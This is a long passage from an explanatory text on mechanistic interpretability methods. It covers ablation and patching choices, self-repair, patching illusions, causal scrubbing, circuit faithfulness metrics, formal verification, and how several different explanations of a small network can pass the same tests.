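Wang and colleagues used specially built sentences to control what replaced the normal activity of the S-inhibition heads. Every intervention involves a choice of replacement. If researchers alter part of a network and its answer changes, they have found a causal effect, but their explanation of it can still be false. The measured effect depends on the replacement and on how the rest of the network reacts, as well as on what the part normally does.

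### Four ways to replace a component's activity

Let a component's activity on an input x be c + v(x), where c is its average over the study's inputs and v(x) is its deviation from that average. Suppose a score such as the logit difference rises by w for each unit of activity. The usual interventions then lower the score by different amounts.

| Intervention | Replacement | Fall in the score | Question |
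|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | w × (c + v(x)) | Does the output depend on this component being active at all? |
| Mean ablation | The component's average | w × v(x) | Does it matter how this input differs from the average? |
| Resample ablation | The value on a random other input x′ | w × (v(x) − v(x′)) | Does it matter that the value came from this input? |
| Activation patching | The value on a chosen input x* | w × (v(x) − v(x*)) | Does the component carry the particular difference between x and x*? |

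Only zero ablation removes c, the constant part. If later components rely on that constant, zeroing can do a lot of damage even when the component carries no information about the input.

The other methods also have problems. An average may be a value that never occurs, since a neuron that is always at either 0 or 10 can have an average near 5. Resampled values occur in practice, but they may conflict with activity in the rest of the network, which is still processing the original input. They can also push the network toward a wrong answer. In the indirect object task, activity from another sentence adds evidence for the wrong name, whereas mean ablation mostly removes evidence for the right one. That may be why the 26-head circuit did so much worse when the replacement activity came from individual sentences.

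The direction of a patch also affects which components seem important, as Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda explained in 2024 with a simple case. Suppose a network answers correctly only if two heads both work. Corrupting either head in a normal run ruins the answer, so both seem important. Restoring only one head in a corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, so neither seems important. If one working head is enough, corrupting either head alone has no effect, but restoring either one recovers the answer.

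### Eighteen neurons and the Lion King

In an essay published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire described an intervention on Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. The model answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the film's villain. When a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons, identified using an attribution graph, was removed, the model answered "Simba", the film's hero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports that the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, compared with 0.91 after 18 random neurons were removed from the same layers.

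This is good evidence for an effect claim. Removing random neurons showed that the model can lose 18 neurons from those layers without changing its answer. But "Simba" is also a character in the film, so the model still had information about the film from elsewhere. The riddle also takes two steps, with "Simba" as the intermediate answer. Yavuz found that when three small models fail at riddles like this, they typically give the intermediate answer. Several kinds of damage might therefore turn "Scar" into "Simba", including damage to neurons that do not represent the film. The public account of the demonstration omits how Goodfire removed the neurons and why it chose 18.

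The main claim of Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* does not depend on this example. He argues that people can read most single neurons directly, without first training a second network to separate their features. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one job.

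He thinks many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions began with one function and then took on related ones. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He bases this on watching neurons change during training, which is the right kind of evidence for a claim about how they developed. Without such a record, the idea would be too easy to apply, because people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things.

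Other researchers had already found neurons more useful than commonly thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. In November, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automatic description of when that neuron is active doesn't mention John.

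Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested its neuron descriptions by giving them to a language model. Given a neuron's description, the model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, and a description like "boats" only has to be roughly right to tell a passage about boats from a random one.

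Several researchers are unconvinced. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

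Another objection is that eighteen neurons can be only a small part of what a model uses to answer a riddle, even if each has a clear meaning. Tigges and colleagues had found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model's expert neurons raised its loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in 23 models and counted how many neurons each model needed to keep per token. Larger models kept a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 needed 187,000.

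### Twelve neurons that pass the usual checks

Whether a neuron is readable is a separate question from whether it carries the content of a particular answer. Yavuz showed that the usual evidence can easily fail to settle the second question.

The first of the paper's two studies tested Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller relative of Goodfire's model, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one. He zeroed every neuron in two layers, one at a time, and for each question chose twelve neurons that strongly affected the margin or were likely to, according to a quick estimate. He then measured the margin for all 4,096 combinations of the twelve.

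The results looked like those of a successful circuit study:

- Zeroing all twelve neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers changed it by about 0%.
- The effects added up almost perfectly. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effect of any combination with an R² of 0.99, and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably.
- The combinations that mattered most for one wording of a question also mattered most for other wordings, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 1.00.
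- On ten new questions, the same neurons cut the margin by 24%, and random ones again did almost nothing.

Yavuz then tested the plausible explanation that these neurons store or retrieve capitals by replacing their activity with the values they had on other capital questions. If the neurons carried "Paris", values from a question about Stockholm should have disrupted the answer. The margin changed by 0% when the other question had the same correct letter and by about 1% when it had a different one. Replacing the values with their average over other questions made no difference either.

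The neurons were active at almost the same level on every question. Their typical activity was 2.53, and it typically differed from its average on other questions by only 0.12, so c, in the terms used above, was about twenty times as large as v(x). Zero ablation removed a constant that the model needed, and the other methods left it in place.

A constant signal also explains why the group passed the other checks. If the model relies on the same signal for every question, removing it will do similar damage on new questions and new wordings. Passing those checks was therefore no evidence that the neurons had anything to do with capitals. One neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even when the options changed places, which might have been a warning that the signal didn't depend on the question.

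Yavuz recommends a content-matched control for demonstrations of this kind. Researchers keep the same neurons but replace their values with those from inputs that have the same form and different content. This tests whether the content in those neurons matters, which is a separate question from whether the choice of neurons matters, the one tested by using random neurons.

The study does not establish what the twelve neurons do. They could carry something that all the questions share, such as the fact that the answer should be a letter. Replacing their values with values from a completely different kind of prompt would help test that. The study also covered only one small model and one type of question, and it did not test Goodfire's neurons, so it doesn't refute the Lion King demonstration. In the paper's second study, on two-step riddles, values from other riddles did disrupt the answers,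 so content-matched controls don't always come out negative. The equivalent test for the Lion King neurons would be to replace their values with those from a riddle about another film.

### When other components react

When a component is ablated, others may compensate for it. This self-repair explains why GPT-2 Small's performance fell so little when Wang and colleagues removed its three name movers. If a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.5, other components must have made up the remaining 1.5. A researcher who looks only at the total change would conclude that the head hardly matters.

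In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how a language model with 7 billion parameters recalls facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often compensated. They named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. These backups formed in a model trained without dropout, as did the redundant induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied.

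Some self-repair can be explained by weaker suppression of the answer, without assuming that training kept backup heads for emergencies. Callum McDougall and colleagues (2023) examined one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 Small, the heads that Wang and colleagues thought might help the model to hedge. The head lowers the logit of a word that appeared earlier in the text if previous layers already predict it strongly. When researchers remove the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the indirect object task to this effect.

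In 2024, Rushing and Nanda described an even simpler cause, which is that a transformer rescales the residual stream before it calculates the output. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what remains. They found that this can restore up to 30% of the head's direct effect. Neither cause requires a backup component, so the resilience may be a by-product of ordinary operation.

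Researchers can avoid self-repair by measuring a head's direct effect while holding every later component at its original activity. This measure excludes the head's influence on later components, which is the entire function of the S-inhibition heads. The total effect includes that influence, so a large gap between the direct and total effects is a finding about how later components respond to the head.

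### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

A successful intervention can also be misleading. Researchers often patch only one direction in a layer's activity, hoping to change a single feature and nothing else. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that such a patch can have exactly the predicted effect through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

Their argument works in a tiny network with three neurons. Given a number x, the neurons have activities (x, 0, x), and the output is

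0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first has no effect on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero, although the output would change if it became active.

Now suppose a researcher believes that the network stores x in an equal mixture of the first two neurons, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. To test this, the researcher runs the network on x = 3 and patches in the value along that direction from a run on x = 7. The activities change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 0 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. This is the same output the network gives when x = 7, so the test supports the researcher's belief even though it is false.

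Only the first neuron varied with x, and only the second had any effect. By joining them in one direction, the researcher used the first neuron's variation to drive the second. Makelov and colleagues suggest checking for this by removing the part of the direction that later components ignore. In the example, that leaves only the second neuron, which is zero in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. They found a similar case in one of GPT-2 Small's MLP blocks during the indirect object task.

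In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so the check can reject an explanation that both sides would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

The second neuron in the three-neuron network is clearly dormant, but in a large model most directions mix activity that affects later components with activity that doesn't, so finding such a mixture doesn't prove an illusion. The reply is right about that, but the arithmetic in the example is also correct, so an illusion is still possible. Researchers can look for more direct signs of one by checking whether the patch gives later components inputs outside their normal range, and whether the supposed pathway is active without the intervention.

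### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues reasoned that if they could find where a model stores a fact, they should be able to change the fact there. They gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activity at one place at a time. Restoring the MLP blocks in certain middle layers recovered much of the probability of the correct answer. When they edited the weights of a block in that region, the model gave the new answer they had chosen.

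Peter Hase and colleagues tested the connection between these two results in 2023. For many facts, they measured how much each layer restored the answer and how well an edit to that layer worked. The two measurements were almost unrelated. They could often edit a fact successfully in a layer where the restoration method gave no sign of it. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success much better than the restoration results did. In one variant of the editing task, the restoration results helped predict success, but only slightly.

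A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where a model stores information. The restoration method may still correctly identify where information passes through the model in normal use, and Hase and colleagues did not show otherwise. An edit only has to override that information somewhere before the output, which need not be where the information is stored. Makelov and colleagues think dormant pathways explain part of the mismatch, because an edit in the wrong layer may work by activating one.

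### Turning the whole story into a prediction

Most interventions test one part of an explanation at a time. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which tests the whole explanation at once. Researchers first state which properties of the input each part of the circuit depends on. They then replace each part's inputs with activity from other, randomly chosen texts that share those properties. If the explanation is right, the model should do about as well as before, because the replacements change only what should be irrelevant.

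Chan and colleagues applied this to induction heads in a small two-layer model. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. According to the usual account, the head at the second "Harry" attends to a position whose preceding token was "Harry" and copies the token there, "Potter". The query should therefore depend only on the current token, each key only on the preceding token, and each value only on the token at that position. This meant the researchers could replace the query with one from any other text in which the current token was "Harry", and replace the keys and values by the same rule.

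They scored an explanation by how much of the heads' contribution it preserved:

share recovered = (L₀ − L_scrubbed) / (L₀ − L_model)

L_model is the normal loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L₀ is the loss when the heads' output comes from an unrelated text. The usual account recovered only about a third of the difference between L₀ and L_model. A more detailed account, which let the heads use more of the information that the first layer collects at each position, recovered much more. The usual account was therefore partly right but left out most of what made the heads useful. Checking only that they attend to the right places would not have revealed this.

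An explanation tested by causal scrubbing makes a quantitative prediction, as Orzack and Sober wanted wasp models to do, so researchers can measure how far it falls short. A vague explanation can still score well, though. If researchers claim only that every head depends on the entire text, they cannot replace any activations under the test's rules, and they will recover 100% of the model's performance while explaining nothing. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing how much the explanation allowed them to replace. Chan and colleagues also warn that errors can cancel, so an explanation that omits two opposing influences may still score well.

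### When the score favours the worse circuit

Researchers also use interventions to choose between circuits. They replace everything outside each candidate and keep the one whose output stays closest to the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this method picks the better candidate. They used four tasks in pretrained language models, including the indirect object task, for which earlier researchers had published circuits. They also used ten small models built to contain a known mechanism.

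They took each reference circuit and swapped some of its components for others, which gave them many circuits of the same size. They then scored each circuit S in two ways:

F(S) = −average distance between the model's and the circuit's output probabilities

Q(S) = share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the model's answer

The faithfulness score, F, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Q counts the model's mistakes as well as its right answers, except in the greater-than task, where it counts correct completions. The researchers say that F misranks two circuits when it gives a better score to the one with the lower Q.

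With resample ablation for both scores, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs in the four language-model tasks. With zero ablation for F instead, it misranked 53.4% of pairs in the greater-than task, slightly worse than chance. In one of the purpose-built models, F with zero ablation ranked an altered circuit above the known mechanism in 71.7% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the known mechanism did.

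F also failed on circuits found by automatic search, misranking between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs from each of four methods with resample ablation. Automatic searches are especially vulnerable because they use such scores to decide what to keep. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to prune circuits using faithfulness as the reward, and acknowledges that a high score could be an artefact of that reward. Khadka therefore also checks that removing a circuit destroys the behaviour and that random circuits of the same size do not work. These checks are sensible, but two rival circuits could easily pass both, leaving a researcher to choose between them.

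The evidence against zero ablation is stronger than the evidence against resampling. In the four language-model tasks, the median loss from a misranking was 14 percentage points with zero ablation, but only 1 point with resampling. Geng and colleagues measured Q on 100 prompts with three replacements each, so 1 point is about three runs in 300, and some of these misrankings may be noise. Still, the loss was at least 5 points in 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling. Q also measures the mechanism only indirectly, since it too comes from resample ablation, and a circuit can match the model's answers for the wrong reasons.

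Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and an ablation replaces those signals. One circuit may score better than another only because the replacements disrupt it less. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found signals to restore that made F rank the better circuit higher, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. This success rate is less surprising than it looks, because they could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, and many sets restored a large part of the network. The stronger evidence is the 60 cases in which they succeeded by restoring about 5% of the groups of signals, typically the inputs to a single component.

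### Proofs about circuits

All these tests use a limited number of inputs and replacements. A circuit that matches the model on every sentence in a test may fail on a slightly different one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that can prove a property for every input in a continuous range. Let f_G be the full network and f_C the circuit with everything outside it fixed at α. An input-robust circuit satisfies

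‖f_C(z, α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within ε of the test inputs

where δ is the largest difference the researcher will accept. The software joins a copy of the circuit to the full network, gives both the same input, and either proves that their outputs never differ by more than δ or fails to do so.

A patching-robust circuit has to stay within δ of the network for all activations α that the rest of the network could produce over a chosen range of inputs. This matters for context distortion because testing one kind of replacement shows how the circuit behaves only in that setting, while a proof of robustness covers a range of realistic replacements. The proof doesn't cover zero ablation unless the network could produce those zeros itself.

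Hadad and colleagues also show that calling a circuit minimal can be misleading. In their example, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and its output is always x₂. Three of its components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again, and the network combines them by exclusive or, under which two identical values cancel. Removing any one of the three produces some wrong answers, so each seems essential. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves one component, which always gives the right answer. A test that removes one part at a time, as Shi and colleagues' minimality test does, would accept a circuit three times as large as necessary.

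The experiments so far are on image classifiers commonly used to test verification software, not on large language models. Circuits found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the network after extremely small changes to the input, while the new method could certify its circuits. A proof holds only for the chosen range and tolerance, and a small region around each test image may leave out most of the images that matter. The proof also covers only whether the outputs agree, so the explanation of a certified circuit can still be wrong if a researcher mislabels its components.

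## When several explanations pass the same tests

Even a proof that a circuit matches its network doesn't rule out that another circuit, or another description of the same circuit, matches it equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its parameters always predict different data, so that enough data can single out the true values. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found no work on circuits that stated this uniqueness as an assumption, but many papers refer to "the circuit" for a task as though there could be only one.

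### Two orders of search

A full explanation includes the algorithm the network runs and where in the network each step happens. Researchers can begin with either, and Wang and colleagues began with the location. They found heads that affected the choice between "Mary" and "John", then worked out what each group did. Researchers who work in this order check that the circuit reproduces the network's output and that their interpretation of each part fits its activity.

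Other researchers start with an algorithm and then look for activity that behaves like its intermediate results, as Sutter and colleagues did with their maps. They usually score the match by interchange intervention accuracy. For example, the function XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm for XOR works out "A or B" and "A and B" separately, then answers 1 if the first is true and the second is false.

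Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain neuron stores "A and B". To test this, the researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 0), and patches in the neuron's activity from a source input, (1, 1). In the algorithm, the same swap makes "A and B" true, which changes the answer from 1 to 0. If the network's answer also becomes 0, the pair counts as a match. The score is

accuracy = (pairs of base and source inputs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs)

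XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs. For a language model, researchers can test only a sample.

### One small network, 45,702 explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running the circuit alone. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

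For each of these circuits, the researchers went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate, such as "or" or "neither", that fitted each neuron's activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers then worked in the opposite order, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for them in the network. They found both, in a total of 159 ways, each with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

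They list all 24 readings of one circuit in another of their XOR networks. In half of them the first neuron computes "not both", and in the other half "neither". The difference comes from the cut-off above which the neuron's activity counts as a 1. With a cut-off of −0.003, only the input (1, 1) gives a 0, so the neuron seems to compute "not both". With a cut-off of 0.321, only (0, 0) gives a 1, so the neuron seems to compute "neither". Both readings fit because the neuron's activity falls as the number of 1s in the input rises.

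Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from describing every neuron as a logic gate. "Counts the 1s" might replace both the "neither" and the "not both" readings. Many of the 45,543 readings are probably similar in this way, so the total overstates the number of distinct theories. But "neither" and "not both" are still different claims about what the same neuron computes, and two such claims are enough to show that the criteria do not identify a single explanation.

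Larger networks had more explanations that passed the same tests. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that began with algorithms. These are undercounts, because the larger searches left out the biggest circuits. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way to locate an algorithm.

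Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. A language model learns far more tasks than these networks, but it is also far larger, so we cannot predict from these experiments how many explanations it would allow. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

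### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, so keeping the smallest circuit may not settle the choice. They also ask whether a circuit that gives an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one extra neuron.

A more basic objection is that a network does not have to use the smallest circuit that would work. In the networks Singh and colleagues trained, several induction heads formed, although any one of them could learn the task alone. The smallest sufficient circuit would contain only one head, so it would misdescribe a network that has several.

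When several circuits pass the same tests, testing the rest of the network can help distinguish between them. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a 2026 series on small networks, treats each candidate circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. Several circuits got perfect scores on tests of whether they were sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Two further tests measured how much the environment could do by itself and whether disturbing it mattered. One set of neurons scored highest on both, but versions of that circuit with different connections between the same neurons remained tied.

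### Separate groups of neurons that change the same answer

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can list every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz did this for two-step riddles such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. The study tested three models with between 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, each on 10 or 11 riddles it could solve.

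For each riddle, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activity they had when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of the 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

The whole group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King riddle, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer. The proportion ranged from 3 of 10 riddles in Qwen3-1.7B to 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

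Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. When the final answer's logit was less than 4 above the intermediate answer's, 13 of 15 cases had separate subsets that worked, compared with 4 of 13 when the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation on new riddles.

Arithmetic could produce the pattern without any rival mechanisms. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons will reverse it, so the 12 can be divided into three separate subsets that each reverse the lead. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight out of 12 must overlap. The effects in Yavuz's study roughly added up, though the neurons differed in strength. Separate subsets may therefore be parts of one sum that crosses a threshold. They still undermine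 the claim that a particular four neurons are *the* place where the answer is decided.

### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests directly whether circuits that look different do different things. Its main task is copying: after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict D. The researchers built sequences from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed condition. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

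The circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model. Circuits for the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands. Someone comparing only the diagrams might well conclude that the models have special machinery for copying rare words.

To test this, the researchers took the edges that the search had found for only one band and added them to the edges it had found for every band. If the extra edges were specific to rare words, they should have improved accuracy mainly on rare words. Instead, they improved accuracy on other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands also indicated that the models represented the task the same way for rare and common words.

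The paper calls this "phantom specialization" and compares the extra edges to Gould and Lewontin's spandrels. The edges would be by-products of the search, not of the model's training. When a model can do without any one of several edges, the search still has to keep some of them, and which ones it keeps depends on small differences in the data. Searches on different samples from the same band could therefore find very different circuits. In the largest model, such pairs of circuits shared an average of only 38.5% of their combined edges.

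A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect real specialization. To check this, the researchers trained small models to copy a word after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests that had produced the negative result detected the difference.

In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. This seems to favour specialization, but the researchers attribute it to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. In four of the five models, the difference was reversed for subject–verb agreement, which makes specialized circuitry for rare words less likely. The tests could still have missed an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points,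 depending on the model, or differences inside individual heads.

A claim that a particular edge belongs to the mechanism should hold up when the search is repeated, and the paper recommends keeping only edges that appear in most runs. But the claim that rare and common words share a mechanism can be well supported even though no two searches find the same set of edges.

### Three accounts of how networks combine permutations

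Some rival explanations are harder to reduce to versions of one another. Researchers have trained small networks to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying any two in sequence gives the same result as applying a single one of the 120. The network is given two permutations and must identify that single one. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and is tested on the other 8,640 to see whether it has learned the rule.

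Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Such an assignment is called a representation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives each possible answer c the score

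score(c) = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The right answer scores highest because the three matrices then multiply to give the identity matrix. For addition on a clock face, the matrices are rotations and the method becomes the clock algorithm.

The evidence for the account seemed strong. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores and accounted for almost all of its input and output weights. The researchers could extract the product matrices from the hidden layer. When they removed the parts the account required, performance collapsed, while removing the rest did not hurt performance and often improved it.

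*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies the same kind of network but argues instead that each neuron detects whether the result belongs to a particular set of permutations, called a coset. For example, one coset contains every permutation that moves object 1 to place 5.

The combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when the first step leaves object 1 in the place from which the second step fills place 5. A neuron can check whether these two places match by using a sum. Each of the five places has a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron subtracts one place's number from the other's. If the result is zero, the places match. Any other result rules out the move from 1 to 5, although a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect negative results. There are 25 such checks, one for each object and place,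 and together they identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues found that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. The output scores would follow the trace formula even if the network were counting shared cosets, because the two quantities are correlated. The earlier ablations removed weights that the network would use under either account. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where the matrices are single numbers. They also found that across 228 networks, the vast majority of neurons received almost exactly the same input for every permutation in a coset, which the matrix account does not predict.

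They tested their own account with interventions. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, and reversing both left it at 100%, as the coset account predicts. They also replaced the network's activation function, which turns negative totals into zero, with one that makes them positive. This lowered the network's loss, which the matrix account does not predict.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then repeated these interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not describe. The results went in the same direction, so passing these tests was only weak support for the coset account.

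A third account came with a stricter test, which requires that an explanation make it possible to prove how accurate a network is without running it on every input. The test uses one program for the coset account and another for the third account. Each program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the others. It then calculates the largest possible difference between the idealised scores and the real ones. Wherever the right answer's lead exceeds this difference, the real network must be right.

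They applied both programs to 100 trained networks, whose true accuracy was essentially 100%. The coset account gave a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. Their own account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and computing it took about a third as long as trying every input. They could not get a useful bound from the matrix account either.

Their account fills a gap in each of the others. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues did not specify which numbers a neuron gives to the places, although a poor choice would make some totals almost zero when the places do not match. According to Wu and colleagues, each representation has a small set of vectors that its matrices only swap among themselves. In the paper's main example, this is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and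 the network uses a neuron for each pair (u, v) of them:

score(c) = −Σ [u · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v] × ReLU(w · (u − v))

The dot product u · v measures how closely two vectors align, w is a fixed vector, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When c is the right answer, ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹) is the identity matrix, and the term in square brackets is largest where u and v are the same vector. The ReLU factor sets those terms to zero, which removes the right answer's largest penalties.

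The earlier observations about matrices and cosets both follow from this structure. It also explains the previously puzzling fact that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The first needs a set of 5 vectors and so 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, networks more often learn those whose smallest set has fewer vectors, whereas ranking them by dimension gives the wrong order. Chughtai and colleagues had already published these frequencies, so this was not a prediction in advance, but the accounts do differ on it.

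The coset account gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks, and in many of those the researchers found specific departures from the structure it describes. They also warn that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against the account, since translating it into a different program might have given a better guarantee.

### Letting plausibility decide

Plausibility is sometimes little help in choosing between explanations that pass the same tests, as it would have been for permutations in 2023. The matrix account was elegant and applied to many tasks at once, while the coset account turned each neuron into a sum that anyone can check on paper. Both were plausible, but neither explained how the neurons work together.

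Plausibility is an especially poor guide when many explanations pass the same tests. Suppose that exactly one of 536 readings of a circuit is right. If 90% of true readings and 60% of false ones seem sensible, as in the earlier Bayesian example, about 322 of the 536 will seem sensible. Choosing one of those at random gives a 0.28% chance of being right, compared with 0.19% when choosing from all 536.

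Researchers can safely use plausibility to choose between explanations that always make the same predictions. For example, "not both, but at least one" and "neither both nor none" describe the same function, and if they also assign the same steps to the same neurons, a researcher may as well use the clearer wording. Researchers can also reasonably use plausibility to decide which explanation to test first, but it is a mistake to count it as another test that the chosen explanation has passed.

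### The pragmatic reply

Some researchers deny that explanations need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control what they want to. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever suits the problem. In the dispute over dormant pathways, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended their patching method partly by arguing that its explanations still supported prediction and manipulation.

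This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to steer a model in situations like the tested ones. But control can depend on knowing about the alternatives. A developer who wants to stop a model from doing something might find a circuit that produces the behaviour and remove it. If a second circuit can also produce the behaviour, removing the first won't stop it, even though the explanation of the first circuit was accurate.

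The two formulations of mechanics also predict the same result for every experiment, whereas rival circuits usually match only on the tests that someone has run. The circuits may predict different results for new inputs or other interventions. The pragmatic reply therefore works only if researchers say which predictions they need.

### Fixing the question first

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers do this by defining an interpretability task in three parts before they begin. They choose the questions that the explanation should answer and how much each question matters. They choose what kinds of explanation are admissible, such as circuits of up to 30 heads. And they choose how to measure the error in an answer. The best explanation e is then the one with the smallest value of

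L(e) = average over the questions of D(the network's answer, e's answer)

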